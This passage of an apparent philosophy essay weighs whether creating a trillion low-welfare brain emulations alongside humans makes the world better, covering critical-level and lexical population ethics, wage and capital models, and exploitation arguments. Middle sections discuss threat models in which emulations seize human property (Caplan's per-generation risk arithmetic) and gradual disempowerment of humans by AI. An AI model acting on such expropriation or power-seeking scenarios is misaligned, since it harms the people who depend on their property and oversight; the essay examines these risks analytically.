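A critical-level view gives ems' lives positive weight, but only if they are good enough. In the exchange between Hanson and Armstrong, a translator was glad to be alive but saw no reason to create another person to live the same life. Critical-level utilitarianism makes room for that reaction by setting a level *c* that a new life must exceed before its addition makes the world better. The value of a population whose members live at levels w₁, w₂, …, wₙ is

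(w₁ − c) + (w₂ − c) + … + (wₙ − c),

or total welfare minus *c* for every person.

| Critical level | Human-only world (billions) | Mixed world (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 5,900 |
| 5 | 750 | 850 |
| 5.1 | 749 | 749 |
| 10 | 700 | −4,200 |

The mixed world is better only if the critical level is below 5.1. In general, the level must be less than 0.1 above the ems' welfare, because the humans' gain is only 0.1 per em. Applying a critical level to the humans makes no difference, since both worlds have the same number of them. If Hanson is right that em lives are about as good as ours, the mixed world is easily better at any modest critical level.

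Parfit objected to critical levels in two ways. On one version, lives between zero and the critical level don't affect a world's value. Parfit (2016), *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, says this implies a Callous Conclusion, that it would be no worse if these people's lives were barely worth living instead of reasonably good. The formula above avoids that, since a life at 4 always scores higher than a life at 1. But it counts lives below the critical level against a world, which leads to the Sadistic Conclusion. At a critical level of 10, adding a trillion ems at level 5 lowers the mixed world's score by 5,000 billion. Adding 45 billion ems in torment at −100 lowers it by 4,950 billion, so by this formula it would be better to add the tormented ems. Parfit thought "sadistic" an unfair name, because people who accept the view would regret that anyone suffered, but he couldn't see how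 the view could be true.

A critical level also raises the welfare level at which the Repugnant Conclusion applies, but doesn't remove the conclusion. With a critical level of 10, slightly more than 700 billion people at welfare level 11 are better than ten billion at 80. This is easier to accept if a life at 11 is reasonably good, and the philosopher John Broome supposes that lives just above his critical level are. Thornley (2022) argues in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* that critical-level views can't avoid certain repugnant and sadistic conclusions.

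### Critical ranges

We can use a range of critical levels instead of a single one. On this view, as Nebel (2015) describes it in *Incommensurability in Population Ethics*, one population is at least as good as another only if it scores at least as high at every level in the range. If each population scores higher at some level, neither is better and they aren't equally good.

With a range from 0 to 5, the mixed world is better because it scores higher throughout the range. With a range from 6 to 10, the human-only world is better. With a range from 0 to 10, neither is better. This last result may appeal to someone who can't decide between the two worlds and doesn't think more information would help.

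But even very large changes in the humans' welfare would leave neither world better than the other. With a range of critical levels from 0 to 10, the mixed world would become better than the human-only one only if its humans rose above level 580. They could also fall to −100, a life of torment, without making the mixed world worse, because at a critical level of zero the ems more than make up for the humans' suffering. The view therefore gives us little guidance, since it leaves open whether it would be bad to create a trillion poor ems even when the humans are tormented as a result.

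Nebel points out that a range starting at zero avoids the Sadistic Conclusion but implies a weaker version, in which adding miserable people isn't always worse than adding people with lives worth living. In our example, adding the 45 billion tormented ems would be neither better nor worse than adding the trillion at level 5. Such a range also implies that, for any population of excellent lives, some huge population of mediocre lives would not be worse. A range that starts higher, say at 3, implies the full Sadistic Conclusion.

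Broome objects that there is no good reason for populations to be incomparable merely because one is larger. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student torn between joining the fight in the Second World War and staying with his mother. It makes sense that neither choice was better, because patriotism and love are different values. Adding good lives gives us more of the same value, and no other value counts against it. Nebel agrees. In the mixed world, inequality does count against adding the emulations, but then the conflict between welfare and equality makes the worlds hard to compare, and we don't need a critical range to explain the difficulty.

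### Keeping the best things in life

Parfit wanted to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion without denying that every life worth living makes the world better. He held that extra lives add value without limit, but that enough people with excellent lives are better than any number of people whose lives are much less good. Philosophers call this a lexical view because it ranks values the way a dictionary orders words, by the first letter before the second. Parfit's reason is perfectionist: a huge population with lives barely worth living has lost the best things in life, such as art, science, deep love and friendship, and no quantity of small pleasures can replace them.

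The mixed world hasn't lost them. In the 2016 article, Parfit reuses the name Alpha for a world very much like the mixed one. World A has some number of people at level 100. This Alpha has the same number at level 200, and a million times as many at level 1. Parfit says we ought to accept that Alpha is better than A, because the gain at the top and the fact that the extra lives are worth living together outweigh the inequality. In our example the humans gain less, but there are only a hundred ems per human, and the ems live at level 5.

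Parfit rejects the next step, to a world where everyone in Alpha lives at level 2. Total welfare would rise and the inequality would disappear, but nobody would have any of the best things in life, so he thinks that world would be worse. The corresponding step in our example takes everyone to level 6. If the best things are missing at that level, Parfit can say that the mixed world is better than the human-only world without accepting that the equal world is better than either.

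Lexical views face a well-known difficulty. If we move gradually from excellent lives to drab ones, it is hard to see at what point extra lives, however many, would stop making up for a slight loss of quality. Thornley argues in *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology* that such views must either hold that some good life is better than any number of slightly worse ones, or leave a great many populations unranked. Parfit accepted that neighboring populations may be only imprecisely comparable, so that neither is better. He admitted that this isn't plausible in itself when the loss of quality is slight, but he found the Repugnant Conclusion much harder to believe.

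Jacob Nebel's *Totalism without Repugnance* (2022) puts the lexical element into welfare itself. Parfit allowed that Z might contain more welfare than A and still be worse. On Nebel's view, the population with more welfare is always better, but welfare has an important part and a trivial part, which can't be combined into a single number. No amount of trivial goods adds up to an important one. The important part might include friendship and knowledge, and the trivial part mild pleasures.

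Suppose that all the humans' welfare in our example is of the important kind and all the ems' is trivial.

| World | Important welfare (billions) | Trivial welfare (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 800 | 0 |
| Mixed | 900 | 5,000 |
| Ems alone | 0 | 5,000 |

The mixed world has more important welfare and more trivial welfare than the human-only world. It has more important welfare than the ems-only world and as much trivial welfare, so it is the best of the three. If important welfare takes priority over trivial welfare, the human-only world is better than the ems-only world. This is Caplan's ranking, and we can reach it while granting that every em is conscious.

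Nebel doesn't want important welfare to come first in every case, because a single excellent life would then be better than any number of mediocre ones. But suppose a million mediocre lives are at least as good as one excellent life, and the value of adding a life doesn't depend on who else exists. Then two million mediocre lives are at least as good as two excellent ones, and so on until ten thousand trillion mediocre lives are at least as good as ten billion excellent ones. To avoid this conclusion, Nebel lets small differences in important welfare leave populations unranked, and requires a large difference before it outweighs any amount of trivial welfare. The mixed world is still better than the human-only world, because it has more of both kinds of welfare. But in a footnote to the chapter, Nebel says he has since come to doubt whether values can be incommensurable at all.

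A lexical view could still rank the mixed world below the human-only one if retirement made humans rich but took away something important, such as achievement or a sense of purpose. On such a view, no amount of comfort would make up for the loss, and neither would any number of ems with drab lives.

The ems' lives also probably would not be drab. Parfit came to think that people like us would not lead the drab lives of Z even in very poor conditions, since some would compose long poems or think about hard problems, as some prisoners have done in solitary confinement. He therefore imagined Z populated by beings with much simpler minds. Ems are copies of unusually capable humans, so they don't fit Z well either.

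An em's welfare could also be low because its life contains many of the best things but nearly as much hardship, or because it is a temporary copy whose life is short. Parfit thought a world of very short, happy lives would be significantly less repugnant than a drab one, because it would still contain some of the best things. In his earlier thesis, Nebel imagines simple creatures that divide like amoebae, so often that each life is barely worth living, and finds nothing repugnant in preferring a great many of them to fewer creatures of the same kind with longer lives. If ems at level 5 have friendships, make discoveries and care about their work, some of their welfare belongs in the important column. A trillion of them would need only 0.8 units each in that column to match the whole human-only world, and on a lexical view we would then have no reason to share Caplan's horror at a world of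 ems alone.

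## Whether existing humans would be better off

Much of the case for the mixed world depends on the worked example's assumption that every human gains ten points of welfare. If even one human loses, adding the ems is not a benign addition, and it is a mere addition only if every human's welfare stays exactly the same. Hanson forecasts that humans will get rich, but he means humans as a group, and only under certain conditions.

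### How copying lowers human wages

In the forecast, ems keep making copies until an extra one earns little more than it costs to run. In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson breaks the wage for each type of job into three parts: the cost of renting and running an em's hardware, the cost of training an em for the job divided by the number of trained copies, and whatever extra pay it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the work. If a million copies share training that cost a million dollars, each must earn only one more dollar to cover it, so hardware is most of the wage. A human who does the same job also has to buy food, but can't charge much more than the em does.

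Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, puts this into a standard growth model. Output is

Y = A × Lᵅ × Kᵝ × Mᵞ,

where A is the level of technology, L is labor, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. Labor is the sum of human workers, H, and machines that can replace them, U, such as ems.

While computers are expensive, nobody makes ems, so U is zero and the wage is α × Y/H, which rises with output per person. Once ems are worth making, investors switch between hardware that runs ems and hardware that runs ordinary software until both earn the same. From then on the wage equals what a computer earns, which falls as fast as the price of computers if interest rates are steady. Human wages fall too, because employers in this model treat ems and humans as interchangeable.

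If computer prices halve every two years, and with cautious guesses for the other numbers, annual growth in world output rises from 4.3% to 45%. Output then doubles every 18 months while wages halve every two years. If humans keep a constant fraction of all capital, their income from it grows about as fast as output.

Suppose a household initially gets 95% of its income from work and 5% from capital, and reinvests enough to keep its share of the world's capital. Its income falls by almost half in the first three years, returns to its old level after a little over six years, and then rises rapidly. A household with no capital has an eighth of its old income after six years.

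That recovery depends on very fast growth, which Caplan considers the craziest part of the forecast. In his Econlib critique, he lists zoning, natural resources and location among the obstacles that would slow an em economy, and says he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate. If wages fell as before but capital income grew at only twice the model's ordinary rate, the same household would take about 35 years to get back to where it started.

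Hanson's model has one case in which human wages rise with output even after ems arrive. People may want some services only from a human, perhaps because being served by one is a mark of status, and wages rise this way if those services keep a constant share of output.

### Where the money goes

Accumulating capital has historically raised wages because it made workers scarce relative to their tools. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compare this to having plenty of hammers and few hands. They expect capital accumulation to stop raising wages once machines can do human work, because workers will then be plentiful and whatever they need to work with will become more valuable.

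How much more valuable depends on what can be built quickly. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an issue of the research group Epoch AI's newsletter, uses a production function much like Hanson's, with land as a separate input:

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ.

Here W is land, or anything else that investment can't increase, and the exponents a, b and c add up to 1. Each input is paid what one more unit of it would add to output. We assume that labor receives 60% of income, capital 35% and land 5%. The mixed world in our example has 101 times as many potential workers as the human-only one. If technology stays the same, payments change as follows.

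| | Wage | Return on a unit of capital | Rent on a unit of land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 times the workers, same capital | Falls by 84% | 16 times as high | 16 times as high |
| 101 times the workers and the capital | Falls by 21% | Falls by 21% | 80 times as high |

Barnett thinks the first row could describe the early years, because the world's computing power doubles every few years and nobody could double the American railroad network that fast. If factories and railroads catch up, wages recover most of the loss, and landowners hold the assets that have become much scarcer.

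Better technology could raise wages in either row. Barnett finds this plausible for many years, but not forever. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per worker by more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once invention slows, adding workers to the same land lowers wages. Wages had a floor in the past because workers who earned less than subsistence starved, and the survivors' pay went back up. Workers who run on electricity remove that floor. Barnett puts the chance that human wages fall below human subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

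He also rejects the common reply that humans will always have a comparative advantage in something. Even if they do, and both sides gain from trade, humans may not earn enough to buy the food they need.

The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) is more optimistic about wages. His paper *We Won't be Missed* models an economy in which computers can do any work that people do. A person's pay ends up no higher than the value of the computing power needed to replace them. As computing power grows, labor's share of income shrinks towards zero, and most income goes to the computers' owners. Yet total wages are at least as high as before AI, because if people could produce more by working as they used to in a zone without AI, a competitive economy would already have them doing so.

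The two disagree because in Restrepo's main model only computing power and human skill are scarce. If people also need land or energy, they would have to outbid the machines for it before they could set up their zone, and Restrepo accepts that the argument then fails for wages alone. He replies in a footnote that wages and land rents combined would still rise, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor." That is true of humans as a group, but a tenant who owns no land would not receive the rents.

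Barnett, Restrepo, and Trammell and Patel all write about AI, not ems. Their conclusions about wages carry over to ems fairly well, because they require only a machine that can do a person's job for the cost of running it. Their conclusions about who ends up owning the capital are less certain to carry over, since ems are more likely than most machines to want capital of their own.

More recent work also makes ownership central. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) models an economy with automated production and shows that rents on scarce things such as land and energy connections need not rise. They rise if and only if people end up spending less, in real terms, on automated goods. Whatever the rents are, who receives them depends on who owns the scarce things.

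### Humans who own only their labor

In 1994, Hanson claimed only that allowing uploads makes it *possible* to make *almost* everyone better off. His reason is that total wealth rises, so the winners gain more than the losers lose. The winners could therefore compensate the losers, but this doesn't show that nobody will lose.

Hanson's mechanism works for a person whose wealth is spread over every kind of capital, including shares in firms that lend to ems. That person's other assets gain more value than their ability to earn wages loses. But lenders must be able to protect themselves, for instance by refusing credit to copies of an em who has defaulted on purpose. People whose only real asset is their future earnings would need a way to sell part of those earnings in advance, perhaps in exchange for shares in a mutual fund.

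People would have to sell shares of their future wages early, because nobody will pay much for those shares once ems are competing for the same jobs. In an interview with MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy, Hanson said that the change could happen within five years of its first appearance, and that everyone should have assets or insurance before then. He told io9 that humans without assets "may or may not get charity from other humans." Ems might offer charity by giving these humans the chance to become ems.

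Many people would be in this position. According to Trammell and Patel, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, 42% own no stocks, and the poorer half of households hold about 1% of publicly traded shares. Much of what poorer Americans do own is housing, which is a bad way to profit from automation. The price of a typical American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so most of the house's value comes from the building or from being near other people, and neither helps to make computers or robots. Poor countries would also have worse prospects, because they have grown by putting cheap labor to better use, and cheap labor would no longer be an advantage.

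None of this proves that people without capital would be poorer than they are today. Trammell and Patel's argument is about inequality, and they allow that wages could even be very high. *Life after work*, by Mechanize, a company that favors full automation, argues that even small holdings would probably pay for a comfortable retirement. It concedes that people with almost nothing may live dreary lives and "perhaps even starve", although governments could help them.

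The worked example can include these people without changing its total. Suppose a quarter of humans own nothing and fall from 80 to 30, while everyone else rises to 110. Average human welfare is still 90 and the mixed world still has 5,900 billion units of welfare, so its ranking on the total and average views is the same. But 2.5 billion people would be much better off if nobody had made ems.

### Bostrom's poor rentiers

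In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes a bleaker future in which even humans with savings are poor. The majority might be "idle rentiers who eke out a marginal living on their savings", or on state subsidies, in a world with wonderful medicine and entertainment that they can't afford.

In *Superintelligence 18*, her notes for an online reading group on the book, Katja Grace quotes this passage and doubts that the outcome it describes is especially likely. She thinks humans would do quite well if they had some investments in capital, didn't lose too much of their property to theft or clever maneuvering, and didn't grow too much in number. She doesn't see a large risk of any of these conditions failing.

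Bostrom and Grace assume different things about savings and population. Bostrom describes a Malthusian state, in which the population has grown until little is left for each person, so whatever humans saved is now divided among too many. Grace assumes that humans begin with a useful amount of capital and that it grows faster than their population. *Superintelligence 17*, an earlier set of notes in the same series, summarizes how Bostrom links savings and population. If each new person or digital mind receives something from a common pool, those who reproduce most come to dominate the population, which grows to the limit of its resources. If parents have to provide for their offspring from their own wealth, this needn't happen.

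Grace's assumption about population looks safe on the time scale of an em economy. Hanson mentions the Hutterites, an American religious group that averaged nine children per family for a century. If every couple on Earth did the same and every child survived, the human population would grow by 5 or 6% a year. Capital in Hanson's growth model grows by about 45% a year, so capital per human would still rise. Bostrom's picture becomes more plausible much later, when growth has slowed or people can manufacture babies as well as ems.

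*Superintelligence 17* also reports that population growth would eventually press against resources even without AI, though more slowly. If humans in the human-only world would one day become as poor as those in the mixed world, ems would have made humans worse off only by making them poor sooner.

### Would humans keep what they own?

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson compares humans to today's retirees. We don't kill retirees and take their savings, he says, partly because doing so would threaten the legal and financial system that everyone depends on, and partly because we know and like many of them. Ems who share banks, courts and friendships with humans would have similar reasons to leave them alone. Ems also retire, so an em who helps to rob humans may be setting an example for younger ems to rob retired ems.

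Hanson made the same argument in his 1994 article by noting that short people could get together tonight and kill all the tall people. They don't, because blond people might be next and because some of their best friends are tall. But he recognized that neighboring nations do go to war and that slaves and sharply segregated classes have rebelled, so he warned against shutting ems away from the rest of society or treating them as property.

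Caplan thinks the comparison ignores how fast ems live. Suppose each em generation has only a 0.5% chance of seizing humanity's property. Because ems live through millennia in one human year, he puts the chance of expropriation at around 40% per human year. The arithmetic is

1 − 0.995ⁿ,

where n is the number of em generations in a year, and it gives 40% when n is about 100. At Hanson's typical speed of a thousand times human speed, a year contains about 40 generations of 25 years each, which brings the risk down to 18%. That is still about one in three over two years. The calculation treats each generation as a fresh roll of the dice, whereas a custom that has survived thirty generations may be safer than a new one. Caplan expects the opposite. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, a later assessment, he says the risk would probably rise as ems developed a separate identity and came to see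 humans as people who own most of the wealth and contribute nothing.

When Caplan first raised this, Hanson answered in their exchange on Econlib that he had offered "a reasonable hope", which is different from telling people not to worry. Caplan replied that his own argument made it likely that ems would wipe out humanity about a year into the em era, and asked what was wrong with it. Hanson answered without identifying a flaw. Caplan himself suggests that employers would copy only docile people, so ems would never rebel. If so, his calculation no longer applies, and neither does much of Hanson's picture of ems as ordinary people with ordinary friendships.

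Humans could also lose their position without any rebellion. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments have served people reasonably well because they needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. A state that gets its revenue from taxing AI profits has much less reason to care what its citizens want. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which humans stay rich but have less and less influence over the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which machines outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities.

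Only the second would stop ems from being a benign addition, at least if welfare depends on what people have and not on how much they control. If the economy grows fast enough, the fall that Hanson expects in humans' share of wealth need not hurt them. Output that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year, so humans who went from owning everything to owning 1% would still own some 40 times as much as before. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) predicts a milder version of this. As long as AI respects human property rights, humans and AI would build up capital in parallel in a dual economy, with the human part shrinking towards nothing as a share of the whole.

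Even if humans became 40 times richer, they could afford less food if it cost 100 times as much. And humans may not even keep 1%. One reader of Trammell and Patel's essay argued that capital will probably end up belonging to AIs, since new kinds of capital appear quickly during such a transition and AIs will know better than people which kinds to buy. Ems might gain capital in the same way. Hanson expects selection to favor ems who earn the best long-term returns, and they would think a thousand times faster than competing human investors.

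Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about politics. They think democracy could outlast the need for human labor, because many people may still be able to do a lot of damage, and that ability is also a source of power. The same reader objected that they have in mind biological weapons, which threaten people much more than a state that runs on machines. That objection applies equally to ems, who can't catch a biological virus.

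### Mere addition, benign addition or neither

Even humans who get rich and stay rich may not gain ten points of welfare. Restrepo ends his chapter by suggesting that work has made people feel that others would miss them, and that in an automated economy nobody would miss them. Grace is less worried, noting in *Superintelligence 17* that students and people who live in luxury seem to manage well enough. Some retirees and unemployed people do worse, but Grace suspects this is because they have lost a source of respect that others still have. Caplan complains that Hanson's book hardly discusses how happy humans would be, although becoming rich and leisured almost overnight would be a very large change.

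The gain is also harder to achieve because the welfare levels in the example describe whole lives, while the em era may last only a year or two. A person who lives for 80 years at level 80, but whose welfare doubles for two of those years, would have a lifetime average of 82. To reach 90, they would have to keep most of their new wealth after the em era ends, and Hanson says he can't predict what follows it.

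With the ems still at level 5, the forecast can come out in at least four ways.

| What happens to humans | Humans' welfare | Kind of addition | Mixed world's total (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| They and the ems live in separate economies | All at 80 | Mere, if no injustice is involved | 5,800 |
| All of them own capital and keep it | All at 90 | Benign | 5,900 |
| A quarter own nothing and get no help | 7.5 billion at 110, 2.5 billion at 30 | Neither | 5,900 |
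| Ems take their property | All at 10 | Neither | 5,100 |

The first row is the hardest to bring about, because ems on Earth need land and energy that humans also want, and Hanson's ems do trade. A reader of Caplan's critique imagined the owners of ems keeping all the benefits and trading with nobody, in which case they would matter to the rest of us no more than people in another solar system. Trade normally benefits both parties, but it can hurt others, such as a human lawyer whose client has just hired an em. The same reader's argument that trade could only help, since otherwise nobody would do it, applies only to the parties themselves.

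The second row is the most favorable version of Hanson's forecast. It requires that every human has some capital before wages fall or receives some afterwards, and that the law keeps protecting them. If both conditions hold, Huemer's principle applies and the mixed world is better, even on the view that extra lives have no value.

Without transfers, the third row doesn't seem to me like a minor exception, because a quarter of the people in one of the world's richest countries start with nothing.

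Neither addition principle applies there, because 2.5 billion people would be better off in the human-only world. A totalist still ranks even the fourth row far above a world without ems. Anyone who favored the mixed world because humans gain from it must weigh the owners' gain of 225 billion units against the others' loss of 125 billion.

The owners could make up that entire loss and still be better off. If welfare moved between people one for one, bringing everyone without capital back up to 80 would leave the owners at about 93. They would probably lose less than that, since money does more for people who have none. Taxing the ems could also fund the transfer. The addition becomes benign only if somebody actually makes the transfer and it leaves the recipients at least slightly better off than they would have been without ems.

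## Whether the inequality is unjust when emulations' work pays for human retirement

In Hanson's 1994 account, humans who own shares in firms that lend to ems get richer if enough of the ems' wages goes to repaying the loans. Some of the humans' wealth therefore comes from wages that ems earn but don't keep. This matters for Parfit's third condition for a mere addition, that the added people's existence involves no social injustice. His two groups satisfied it easily because they had no contact. Humans and ems share one economy, and the reason to suspect injustice is the same loan repayments that turn a mere addition into a benign one.

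Suppose that an em earns 100 a year. Power, cooling and wear on its hardware cost 80, and the other 20 is interest for the humans who financed the hardware. With a hundred ems per human, each human receives 2,000 a year, as much as twenty ems earn. The em is at subsistence partly because it pays this interest. If it owned its hardware outright, it would keep the 20.

Taxes would also move money from ems to humans. Hanson thinks politicians would do better to tax ems and compensate the humans who lose out than to ban ems. But in a footnote he grants that, if we count each copy separately, this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich.

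### The charge of exploitation

To exploit people, in the moral sense, is to take unfair advantage of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) explains that the victim may still gain. A hiker lost in the desert who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water is better off than without the sale, but worse off than after a fair one. The charge against the mixed world has four premises:

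1. Humans profit from ems' work.
2. They can do so because ems are vulnerable.
3. The humans' share is unfairly large.
4. Taking an unfair share from vulnerable people wrongs them, even if they are better off than if nobody had dealt with them.

The loans establish the first premise. As for the second, Karl Marx argued that workers under capitalism have to sell their labor because they own nothing to work with and would otherwise starve. Ems at subsistence are in a similar position, and many also start life in debt. Hanson describes copies that run out of money and are "evicted" from their brains and bodies. He expects evolution to favor ems who mind eviction hardly more than forgetting what happened at a drunken party, but the threat of it would still give them a reason to accept whatever work there is.

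The third premise is the hardest to establish. An unequal split of the gains is not enough for exploitation. The hiker gets almost all the gain from the water, since a life is worth far more than $1,000, but nobody concludes that the hiker is exploiting the seller. In the worked example, the mixed world contains 5,100 billion more units of welfare than the human-only world, and ems have 5,000 billion of them. If an unequal split were enough, the ems would be exploiting the humans.

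Other tests judge wages by market conditions instead. On a neoclassical account, employers exploit workers when they pay less than the last worker adds to output, which can't happen under perfect competition. For the philosopher Alan Wertheimer, a fair price is the one a competitive market would produce if nobody could profit from another's ignorance or special desperation. The labor market Hanson describes is extremely competitive, so em wages would probably pass both tests. But the tests may be too lenient. Whether employers can exploit workers in a competitive market seems to be a moral question, which a definition shouldn't settle.

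The economist John Roemer asks whether a group would be better off, and everyone else worse off, if it left society, taking an equal share of all property for each member. Ems are 99% of the population in our example, so they would leave with 99% of the land, shares and computers. They would be much better off, at least at first, and the humans would be much poorer. Roemer's framework also allows for the group to take only what it already owns. Ems who owe money on their hardware would then have nothing to run on, so they would not gain.

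Whether the humans' share is unfair therefore depends largely on who has a just claim to the capital. Humans can say they built it up before there were any ems, but an em copy remembers building it up too. In Hanson's example of the contract lawyer, the original keeps all her possessions and the copy starts with nothing, although both remember earning them.

### Free copying and freedom to quit

One reply is that ems are poor because they copy freely, not because humans own things. Hanson says that ems who make many copies show that they prefer many poorer copies to a single richer one. He compares them to parents who choose the expense of children over a life of leisure.

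This may explain why wages are low, but not why humans should receive the interest. It also doesn't show that every poor em chose to be poor. A few ems willing to copy themselves are enough to lower pay for everyone in a trade, including those who would rather have stayed few and well paid.

Exploiting people can be wrong even when they caused their own difficulties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on exploitation reports an example from the philosopher Matt Zwolinski, in which someone is stranded in the desert through poor planning. A rescuer who demands that person's entire net worth still acts wrongly. Likewise, we could blame ems for their poverty and still think there was a limit on what lenders may take.

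Another reply is that ems would be poor but not enslaved, since in the forecast they work for wages, own property and eventually retire. Caplan doubts that they would be so free, and asks in his Econlib critique why an em's creators wouldn't threaten it with hunger, pain or sudden death. Hanson argues in his book that employers today hardly ever use pain, so it probably doesn't motivate people well in advanced industrial jobs. Caplan responds that employers avoid it because free workers would quit. He points to Stalin's nuclear scientists, who could not quit and were strongly motivated by fear of execution.

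Some ems might be slaves. Hanson warned in 1994 that pirates who stole one copy could make millions more and torture them into working. For other ems, whether the inequality is unjust depends largely on whether they can afford to stop working. An em that must work to pay for its hardware can leave an employer but can't stop working. Many humans without savings are in the same position, and we don't call them slaves. But an em could retire cheaply by running more slowly. At a thousandth of its working speed, it would cost about a thousandth as much to run, though it would also experience less time.

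### Kavka's slave child

Defenders of the mixed world can also say that the ems would not otherwise exist. The philosopher Gregory Kavka devised a case that tests this reply. A couple accepts $50,000 from a wealthy man to conceive a child and hand it over at birth as a slave. In the version that *The Ethics of Procreation* (2010) retells, they want the money for a yacht, and they know they can't revoke the contract after signing. The master turns out to be reasonably enlightened, and the child has a life worth living and does not wish he had never been born.

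Kavka thought the couple's choice outrageous. But if they had refused the contract, they would have had no child, or very probably a different one conceived at another time. It therefore doesn't make this child worse off than he would have been without it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* surveys explanations of how the couple might wrong him anyway. One is that he has a right not to be born a slave. The philosopher James Woodward supports this with the case of a ticket agent who refuses to sell Smith a seat because of his race. The plane crashes and kills everyone aboard. The refusal saves Smith's life but still violates his right to equal treatment.

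Parfit objected that people who are glad of what we did may in effect have waived their right. David Velleman argues that a child does not waive any right by being glad to be alive. The rights view also has difficulty with the case of a couple who are slaves and cannot escape, so that any child of theirs will be a slave too. If every child has a right not to be born a slave, the couple violate that right by having a child, but it is hard to believe that they do anything wrong.

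Hallie Liberto's view that the wrong is exploitation explains the difference between the couple who wanted a yacht and the enslaved couple. Only the first couple profit unfairly from their child's position. This suggests that if anyone wrongs the ems, it is the people who finance them for profit. An em that copies itself for company, in a world where all ems are poor, is more like the enslaved parents.

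David Boonin accepts that even the first couple do nothing wrong. He thinks ordinary cases mislead us, because in those cases a low quality of life usually means that somebody has made a person worse off. Corey Katz considers contractualism, on which we wrong people by treating them in ways we can't justify to them. He argues that someone whose existence depended on our act could reasonably find it justifiable, given the goods that existence brought. But many philosophers resist Boonin's conclusion and would sooner revise their theory of wrongdoing than approve of the contract.

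Whatever we decide about creating the child, the argument from existence doesn't justify keeping him as a slave, because his master could free him and he would then be better off. Humans could likewise cancel an em's debt once the em exists.

A defender of the loans can answer that nobody would make them if borrowers expected cancellation, so ems owe their existence to the enforcement of debts. But a child born because of a slave contract also owes his existence to enforcement, since nobody would have paid for him if courts refused to enforce such contracts, and hardly anyone thinks this is a reason to enforce them. The fact that someone owes their existence to a practice isn't enough to justify it. The defender also has to show that the terms of the loans are acceptable, as the terms of an ordinary loan can be.

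Philosophers debate a similar reply in cases where both parties already exist. According to the non-worseness claim, if someone is entitled not to deal with another person, then dealing with that person can't be morally worse than leaving them alone, provided that both sides benefit and consent and no one else suffers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most theorists of exploitation are skeptical of this claim. Even someone who accepts it need not think better of people who sell generators at inflated prices after a disaster, and could instead think worse of people who stay home and do nothing.

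That second option is less plausible for ems, because few people think it wrong not to create them. The claim also doesn't fit ems very well, because each new copy puts downward pressure on other workers' wages, so others do suffer, and a copy consents only in the sense that it remembers consenting.

### A better outcome from a wrongful act

In Kavka's case, the couple get their yacht, the wealthy man gets his slave and the child gets a life he is glad to have. We could think this outcome contains more well-being than one with no child and still think the contract is wrong. Similarly, someone can hold that the mixed world is better than the human-only one and that creating it wrongs the emulations.

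Huemer's Benign Addition Principle allows this, because it says only that the larger world is better with respect to utility. Parfit's third condition also allows that injustice might make the outcome itself worse. If it does, how bad the injustice must be to cancel the mixed world's advantage depends on how much value ems' lives add. If they add none, the only advantage is the humans' gain of 100 billion units, and an injustice as bad as a loss of 0.1 units per em would cancel it. On the total view, the mixed world leads by 5,100 billion units, so the injustice would have to be as bad as a loss of 5.1 units per em, slightly more than all the welfare in an em's life.

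The distinction also affects what governments should do. Allen Wood warns that preventing exploitation can leave vulnerable people even worse off than if they were exploited. This is a serious worry for ems who already exist, because an em that can't legally work for low pay may be unable to afford its hardware. But it's no objection to a ban on making ems in the first place, when there are no ems for the ban to harm. Someone could therefore support a ban on making ems but, if ems were made anyway, oppose banning the work that kept them running.

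### A permanent owning class

Relational egalitarians object to unequal relationships rather than to the gap in welfare. In their view, people are unequal when some must obey others, live at their mercy or count as their inferiors. They could accept the inequality in Parfit's Alpha, where distance keeps the groups apart. But they would object to a permanent class of human owners even if ems had a welfare level of 89 and the humans beside them had 90.

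Nicholas Vrousalis's account of exploitation has a similar basis. He thinks that you exploit people when you use your power over them to enrich yourself, even if the terms are fair. Richard Arneson finds it hard to see what would be wrong with it in that case. Someone selling sandwiches has some power over a hungry customer, but does no wrong by charging the normal price. In *Exploitation, Solidarity, and Dignity*, Gilabert combines power and fairness, defining wrongful exploitation as using greater power to make others benefit you more than they ought to.

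It is unclear how much power humans would have over ems. In his Econlib critique, Caplan says the humans in Hanson's forecast would be "fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge". Hanson answered a reader there that control isn't always so easy, and asked him to consider how much control stockholders have over public firms today. If Hanson is right, humans might receive a large income from an economy that ems run. Ems could even dominate humans, who would depend on them to respect their property. And if ems can acquire capital, the owning class need not be permanent. Relational egalitarians therefore have a much stronger case against a law that bars ems from owning property or voting than against one that merely leaves humans richer.

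They might also complain that humans take without giving. Stuart White argues that it is unfair to enjoy the benefits of other people's cooperative work while being unwilling to contribute in proportion. He was criticizing a universal basic income, but the argument seems to apply at least as well to people who live on interest from ems. Hanson compares these people to retirees, who have usually done their share. That is also true of humans who worked and saved before the ems came, but not of those who inherited everything.

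These complaints give us reason to change how humans and ems live together but, as with maximin, much less reason to prefer a world without ems. That world avoids the hierarchy only because the people at the bottom never exist.

### What Bostrom and Shulman propose

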